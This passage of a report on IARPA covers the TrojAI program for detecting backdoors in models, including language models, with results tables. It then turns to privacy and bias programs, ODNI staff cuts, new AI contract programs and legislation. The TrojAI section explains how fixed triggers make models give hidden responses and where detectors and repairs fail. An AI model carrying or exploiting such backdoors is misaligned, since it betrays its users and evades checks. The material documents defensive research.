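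Four teams took part, led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Several universities worked within these teams, including Purdue, whose detectors were among the best. NIST ran the tests with help from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia.

### How NIST tested the detectors

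The testers trained 19,264 models during the program, about half of them with Trojans. They started with image classifiers and moved on to models that judge the sentiment of a text, answer questions, find objects in pictures, steer a simulated agent or detect malicious software. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

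For each round, NIST typically divided the models into three sets. It published the first, with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the second on its own computers for the official test, and usually held back a third to check whether teams had tuned their software to the official test by submitting repeatedly. Teams sent in their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. The results appeared on a public leaderboard. Outside researchers could also enter, although fewer did than IARPA had hoped.

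NIST made the task harder over time by publishing fewer examples. The teams had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in the first round, in June 2020, and 12 in the language model round of April 2024. The later rounds were more realistic, because an agency checking a new kind of model is unlikely to have a thousand similar ones with known Trojans.

A detector had to give the probability p that a model contained a Trojan. NIST at first scored this mainly by cross-entropy:

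−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a model with a Trojan and 0 for a clean one, and lower scores are better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69. This measure rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score did in the forecasting tournament, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more severely. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a Trojan scores 2.3, and giving it 0.999 scores 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving their detectors.

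NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives every Trojaned model 0.4 and every clean model 0.3, its AUC is 1, although its cross-entropy of 0.64 is barely better than guessing. AUC measures how well a detector tells the models apart, but it does not show where an agency should set the threshold for rejecting a model.

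### Two ways to find a Trojan

The teams converged on two main methods. One is to inspect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. ICSI's version calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the average, extremes and spread, along with measures of structure from linear algebra. It then trains an ordinary classifier on models known to be clean or Trojaned to learn which statistics tend to differ. The method doesn't need to run the suspect model, so it is usually fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes for all the models in one round, but 34 hours in a round on object detection.

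The other method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software searches for a small change that would make the model assign a set of ordinary pictures to the same wrong category, and it repeats the search for each category. A clean model should need large changes, so a small pattern that works on many pictures is suspicious. This method takes much more computing, but it can show an analyst what the trigger may look like. In a 2024 competition, one of the test teams used image-generating software to make reconstructed triggers clearer and asked people to identify them from eight options. About 92 percent recognized a clownfish, but only 5 percent recognized a wood-grain texture.

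Purdue adapted the idea to language models with a detector called BAIT. Because there are too many possible trigger phrases to search, BAIT looks for the hidden response instead. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word, even after unrelated prompts. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to one continuation. On 125 language models it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods.

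Reese and colleagues report the AUCs below. The first column of scores is for ICSI's weight inspection, and the second is for the best team using trigger inversion. A dash means they give no figure.

| Round | Task of the models | Models in test | Weights | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 144 | – | 0.91 |
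| December 2020 | Image classification | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of text | 480 | – | 0.94 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 384 | – | 0.92 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | – | 0.92 |
| January 2022 | Summarizing text | 420 | – | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | – | 0.96 |
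| September 2022 | Image classification | 216 | – | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Malicious PDF files | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Simulated agent | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | 240 | 0.95 | – |
| August 2023 | Simulated agent, varied setting | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
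| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | – | 1.00 |

These are good results for a problem that researchers had barely studied when the program began. Weight inspection worked well on small models, while trigger inversion stayed accurate on larger ones such as the object detectors. Both did poorly on the network traffic models. The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 models, too few to tell a perfect detector from a good one.

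The scores also make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice, because about half the test models had Trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of Trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. In a TrojAI round, nine out of ten of its warnings would be correct. If only one model in a thousand had a Trojan, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. An agency could still use such a detector to choose which models to examine more closely, but it could not discard every flagged model.

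### Unfamiliar and larger models

Detectors often failed on models from outside their own round. NIST took the detectors that teams had built for the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One of Arm's detectors did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Purdue's group improved over time, and its detectors for the third round also worked well on the first and fairly well on the second. All three rounds involved the same basic task, so even Purdue's detectors were far from general. Moving from images to text took substantial new work.

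In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, which is a sign of overfitting. But they did about equally well on the official test and the held-back set, so teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the official test through repeated submissions. In later analysis, many detectors still worked when a model's design changed, but their performance depended heavily on how the model had been trained and on the kind of trigger.

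Detectors could also mistake accidental flaws in clean models for Trojans. For example, a classifier may learn that cows appear on grass and then mistake other things on grass for cows. An attacker could exploit this flaw in the same way as a Trojan, so a false alarm of this kind may still reveal a real weakness. The testers tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and resistant to tampering. Models in ordinary use may be less carefully made, so false alarms could be more common outside the program.

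Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and say that their size makes traditional detection methods impractical. The perfect score of April 2024 came in a round that covered a narrow case, in which fixed phrases triggered fixed responses. When the testers tried the four best detectors on a dozen poisoned models left out of that round, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. The program did not test reasoning models, AI agents or models as large as those that leading companies now sell, so its results provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

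In the final year, teams also tried to remove Trojans from models, though nobody could guarantee that a repaired model was free of them. NIST scored repairs by multiplying the share of the Trojan's effect removed by the share of normal performance kept, so a perfect score was 1. SRI reached 0.97 on image classifiers. In results from late 2024 for language models, the leading entry scored only 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two thirds of the time.

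TrojAI's most lasting product may be its collection of models, which researchers elsewhere can use to test new detectors. The program manager told SIGNAL Magazine, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, that the program was influencing related research before it had finished. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether intelligence agencies now check their models with TrojAI's tools.

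### Privacy and language models

SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), which IARPA launched in 2019, dealt with a different risk, that a model can reveal the data used to train it. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct some of that data. This matters to an agency that trains a face recognition model on secret photographs and then wants to share the model. SAILS sought defenses for models that handle speech, text and images. The defenses had to work both against attackers who could only query a model and against those who had a full copy of it.

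BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) grew out of IARPA's interest in using large language models to summarize intelligence. In 2023, it asked researchers how to identify and measure the models' biases and vulnerabilities. Its concerns included one-sided analysis, invented facts, leaks of sensitive information and reliance on bad sources. Teams were to choose an area, describe how a model could fail in it, and build efficient tests for those failures. They were then to reduce the failures or find safe ways to work with an imperfect model.

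BENGAL's task is harder to score than TrojAI's in one respect. NIST knew which models had Trojans because it had made them, but reasonable analysts can disagree about whether a summary is biased. These failures can also occur without an attacker, so even a model from a trusted supplier can have all of them.

### Applied AI

IARPA continued to build AI tools for analysts while it studied the risks. SMART combined images from several satellites to find and follow changes on the ground, such as heavy construction. HIATUS developed software that uses a text's style to identify its author and explains the match in terms a person can check. It also worked on rewriting texts so that their style no longer identifies the author.

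BRIAR aimed to recognize people from hundreds of metres away or from drones, using their face, body shape and gait. It addressed conditions in which Janus-era software had failed, such as air turbulence and steep camera angles. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* lists Lars Ericson as a manager of both programs. The ACLU's objection to Janus applies at least as strongly to BRIAR, since people are even less likely to notice a camera at that distance.

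## Staff cuts and faster AI programs, mid-2025 to December 2026

From mid-2025, IARPA got a new director, orders to favor short-term work, and a faster way to award contracts. Its parent office, ODNI, lost about a quarter of its staff between January and August 2025. ODNI made further cuts in 2026, and its head changed twice that year.

### A new director and new orders

Rick Muller left IARPA in July 2025. On July 21, the quantum computing company IonQ (2025) announced that Muller, whom it called a former IARPA director, was joining that month as vice president of quantum systems. Wikipedia dates the departure to December, probably because Muller's successor, Russell Miller, became director only then. IARPA's *Leadership* page lists no head of the agency for the months between. Jack Cooper, a mathematician who had managed three IARPA programs, became acting deputy director in July, according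 to IARPA's *Dr. Jack Cooper* (2025), and may have run the agency in practice.

IARPA's orders changed during this gap. On August 20, 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganization called "ODNI 2.0". According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan, Gabbard directed IARPA to fund solutions to the agencies' near-term problems "rather than investing in long-term concepts" that might prove irrelevant to them. ODNI had founded IARPA for nearly the opposite purpose.

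Miller is responsible for carrying out the change. Miller's official biography mentions a career in public service but no scientific field, whereas earlier directors such as Porter and Muller were scientists. Miller wants IARPA to become the intelligence community's authority on its advanced technology needs. IARPA's current priorities include sensing, microelectronics, commercial space, open-source intelligence and "applied SI". SI apparently stands for superintelligence, and the agency now uses it where it previously wrote AI.

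### Staff cuts at ODNI

Sources disagree about how many people ODNI lost, partly because they start from different totals and mix completed cuts with planned ones. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* gives staff numbers for 2025. The fact sheet and a press release by ODNI (2025) mostly give percentages, and the two documents differ although they describe the same plan. For 2026, the news site MeriTalk reports rounds of layoffs but not their size.

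| Date | Staff or size of cut | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Slightly under 2,000 staff | Defense One |
| August 2025 | About 1,500 staff | Defense One |
| August 2025 | More than 500 gone, a cut of nearly 30 percent | ODNI fact sheet |
| Planned after August 2025 | Another 200 to go, for a total cut of about 35 percent | Defense One |
| Planned by September 30, 2025 | Total cut of over 40 percent | ODNI press release |
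| Planned, no date | Total cut of nearly 50 percent | ODNI fact sheet |
| July 26, 2026 | Fourth round of layoffs in 2026 complete, size unknown | MeriTalk |

Starting from 2,000 people, the three planned cuts would leave about 1,300, 1,200 or 1,000.

ODNI said the plan would save at least $700 million a year. The fact sheet itemizes only $86 million, from three intelligence centers and the National Intelligence University, and lists no saving from IARPA. The $700 million is more than the entire public part of ODNI's management account for fiscal 2026, which is $678.9 million, so some of the savings must come from classified funds. Because IARPA's budget is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the savings come from the agency.

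Gabbard's resignation became public on May 22, 2026. President Trump first announced that her deputy, Aaron Lukas, would take over temporarily, according to the Washington Examiner's *Who is Aaron Lukas, Tulsi Gabbard's interim replacement at ODNI?* (2026). But Bill Pulte became acting director in June. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes voter-restriction bill*, described Pulte as an inexperienced loyalist.

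Pulte announced on July 26 that ODNI had just finished its fourth round of layoffs since the change of leadership. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, had objected in a letter of June 22. They accepted that some reductions were possible, but argued that no acting director should restructure the office, especially without consulting Congress. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, wanted ODNI to shrink much further and had proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff.

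Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee, then became DNI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 5, in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, that Clayton would also lead White House AI policy. In November he also took over the White House cyber office until the Senate could consider a permanent head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton, who ultimately oversees IARPA, now has far more influence over AI policy than any earlier DNI, but probably less time for a small research agency.

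None of these sources gives the number of jobs lost at IARPA itself. The agency survived a reorganization that closed or absorbed several other parts of ODNI, and at least some of its older programs continued. In November 2026 the leadership page still listed a manager for WRIVA, which builds realistic 3D models of places from a few images. But both research offices had acting heads, and IARPA had no permanent deputy director until Cooper's appointment in August 2026. IARPA's *Newsroom* lists nothing between August 12, 2025, when the agency called for proposals on radio signals, and December 16, when it invited companies to hear about a new kind of program.

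### The Emerging Technology Accelerator

IARPA calls the new kind of program the Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA). *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) describes "lean, agile programs" to close the gap between a promising technology and one that an intelligence agency can use. More than 550 people attended the Proposers' Day in Rockville, Maryland, on January 7, 2026. On April 29, the agency called for proposals for five AI programs, which its announcement (IARPA, 2026) presented as part of ODNI 2.0.

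The Interior Department handles the contracts through its Interior Business Center, which buys goods and services for other parts of the government. It plans to award several prototype other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, lists three ways for a project to qualify, any one of which is enough:

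- A nonprofit research institution or "nontraditional defense contractor" does a significant part of the work. The latter is roughly a company that has not recently held Pentagon contracts under the full federal cost accounting standards.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

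A large defense company can therefore take part only if it brings in a suitable partner or finds a third of the money elsewhere. Universities can also qualify. According to Granted AI, a grants database, the lead contractor must be based in the United States, foreign organizations can join only as members of an American team, and government agencies and federally funded research centers cannot bid.

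Bidders begin with a short white paper. IARPA invites the best bidders to submit a full technical proposal and may also ask for a detailed cost proposal. Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), a summary of the contract documents, lists the main criteria as scientific merit, relevance to IARPA's mission and a realistic use of resources. IARPA guaranteed that it would accept white papers for four weeks, until May 27. After that, the program manager could stop accepting them if enough had arrived. The government published no estimate of how much it would spend.

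The accelerator changes how IARPA awards contracts more than how it judges research. Each program still has numerical measures, milestones and independent testing. The announcement keeps the old aim of funding "high-risk, high-payoff research", according to HigherGov's *Doi-Eta-Fy26-30* (2026), although Gabbard's order suggests a move away from that aim.

The length of the programs is less clear. The announcement covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, but that is the period for the whole accelerator. A separate attachment sets each program's schedule, which IARPA can change after reviewing proposals. The word "lean" suggests programs shorter than IARPA's usual three to five years. According to another contract listing, *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), the government had amended the announcement seven times by mid-June, and it is now marked as closed. The listings show no awards.

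### The five programs

ARCADE is meant to help engineers design electronic circuits. Engineers have to choose from a huge range of components, each with its own technical data sheet. Teams will build an AI assistant that reads data sheets and circuit diagrams and helps engineers pick parts quickly. IARPA plans to provide a starting library of components and expects the full collection to include tens of thousands of data sheets.

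COSMIC addresses gaps in commercial satellite coverage. A satellite usually photographs a place only when it passes overhead, so the program will combine data from commercial sensors with public information about locations to build a model that approximates continuous monitoring. An AI agent, software that can carry out a series of steps by itself, will then use the model to answer analysts' questions. COSMIC partly aims to add recent AI to the kind of work that the SMART program began.

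LOCUS, short for Location Using Sound, is meant to work out where someone filmed a video when the file doesn't record the location. The software will use both picture and sound. A siren, for example, can help identify the country when the street looks like many others.

DECIPHER looks for slang, jargon, acronyms and coded terms in several languages. The software must detect when a word has a special meaning, define it from context, and track how that meaning changes. An ordinary language model may do this poorly because a term can appear, or change its meaning, after the model is trained.

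MOVES teams will try to diagnose neurological movement disorders from poor-quality video by extracting the motion of a person's skeleton and ranking clips by how useful they are for a diagnosis. Smith mentions uses in healthcare and intelligence but doesn't specify the intelligence uses. One obvious possibility is assessing a foreign leader's health from public appearances. This raises an objection similar to the ACLU's complaint about face recognition, since people could be examined on video without their knowledge or consent.

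The programs differ in how easy they are to score. Testers can check LOCUS fairly easily with videos whose location they know. They can compare MOVES's results with doctors' diagnoses, but only if they have enough footage of patients. Bidders asked IARPA about the supply and anonymity of this data. DECIPHER and COSMIC are harder to score because a definition or an answer can be partly right. For ARCADE, the most useful test would be whether engineers produce working circuits sooner, but that takes longer to measure than whether the assistant finds the right part.

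Each of the five programs applies AI to a specific task, and several could build on models that companies already sell. None of them studies the security of AI models, which was TrojAI's subject.

### The Solutions Marketplace

On August 1, 2026, IARPA began accepting product pitches through its Solutions Marketplace, an online catalogue of technology for intelligence agencies. The nonprofit Applied Research Institute runs it. According to Washington Technology's *IARPA launches new acquisition marketplace* (2026), the institute had already set up similar marketplaces for several defense bodies, including the Air Force and DARPA. A manager at the institute estimated that the oldest marketplace, which opened in November 2022, had attracted more than 500 new suppliers.

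IARPA (2026) explains the process in a set of questions and answers. A company, university or individual submits a short unclassified video that covers the problem, the technical approach, the benefit to intelligence work and the pricing. Assessors review the videos every month and send back ratings and comments. They mark successful products as "awardable" and add them to the catalogue, and government buyers can then negotiate a contract without holding another competition. Unsuccessful bidders can revise and resubmit their pitches. The marketplace accepts submissions until July 31, 2027, according to *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026).

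The marketplace could help with transition, long a weak point for IARPA, because suppliers may already have a working product and the buyers are the agencies themselves. IARPA's marketplace page lists AI security among its topics, along with secure communications and biometric recognition. However, the process has no equivalent of the shared tests in IARPA's research programs. An "awardable" rating means that assessors judged a pitch favorably, but it does not guarantee a sale or show that the product works on an agency's data. Agencies could begin searching the catalogue in September 2026, and IARPA's marketplace pages do not report how many products agencies have bought.

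### What Congress did

Congress enacted the intelligence authorization for fiscal 2026 in December 2025, as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The intelligence part has no section devoted to IARPA, but it calls for a plan for "optimized staffing" at ODNI.

The final act left out a proposal that might have helped IARPA's suppliers. The Senate's version would have created an Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Fund of up to $75 million, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The DNI could have used it for grants, purchases or investments to help small and nontraditional companies move their products from research to a prototype or into production, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Fund*. The marketplace makes it easier for companies to find a buyer but does not provide this kind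 of funding.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would cut the public part of the management account by about 16 percent, from $678.9 million to $568 million. Section 303 would abolish several ODNI offices and positions, but not IARPA. It would close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created to help agencies adopt commercial technology, leaving IARPA's marketplace with less competition inside ODNI. The bill also contains two sections on AI research, one on the risk that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict and the other on how hostile AI systems might interact with those of the intelligence agencies.

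Section 604 could matter more to IARPA than the list of abolished offices. It would stop ODNI from using the management account to support "analytic collaboration", including research, with tax-exempt nonprofits that receive money from any foreign government, with some exceptions. The rule seems aimed at think tanks, but many private American universities are also tax-exempt nonprofits, and some receive foreign government money. It would affect their work for IARPA only if that research counts as analytic collaboration and the account pays for it, and neither is clear from the text.

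In the bill's latest recorded step, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended on August 5 that the Senate pass it.

### Speed against long-term research

ODNI's leaders defend the changes mainly as a way to move faster. In a July press release (IARPA, 2026), Lukas called for going beyond conventional research and development so that American companies could deliver technology faster and more cheaply. Cooper spoke of "bureaucratic delays that the IC simply cannot afford". Gabbard objected instead that long-term projects might never be relevant to the agencies.

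IARPA's history offers some support for both complaints. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition ended in 2020, shortly before language models made its machine forecasts look primitive. MICrONS has been valuable to neuroscience but has not yet delivered the better algorithms that IARPA wanted. Companies now improve AI so quickly that a team working toward targets set three years earlier may finish with something an agency could buy. However, a long program can move to newer technology. TrojAI began with image classifiers and had moved on to large language models by 2024.

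Most of the arguments for long-term research date from before 2025. Steven Nixon argued when IARPA was founded that agencies under pressure would never pay for such work themselves. Dimitrios Donavos, the host of IARPA's own podcast, made a similar case in *High risk high payoff part 1*, saying that the agency starts with "ideas that often seem impossible". The Democrats who opposed the 2026 layoffs defended ODNI's staff and structure, but their published objections did not mention IARPA's research.

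Quantum computing is an example of what long-term funding can do. IARPA was already a major funder of the field in 2009, when there was almost no commercial market. Muller left in 2025 for a quantum company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. A rule that favored near-term needs would probably have excluded most of IARPA's early quantum work. Gabbard's supporters could reply that private investors can now take over, and for quantum computing they may be right.

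The disagreement therefore depends largely on who else would fund the research. Companies are already developing much of the AI needed for tasks like those in the accelerator, so short programs to adapt it make sense. But individual agencies have the most reason to fund work on near-term problems themselves. If IARPA concentrates on those problems, the intelligence community will have no research agency dedicated to the work that its members neglect. Clayton has not publicly reversed Gabbard's order, and in November 2026 IARPA still described Miller as leading its transition within ODNI 2.0.
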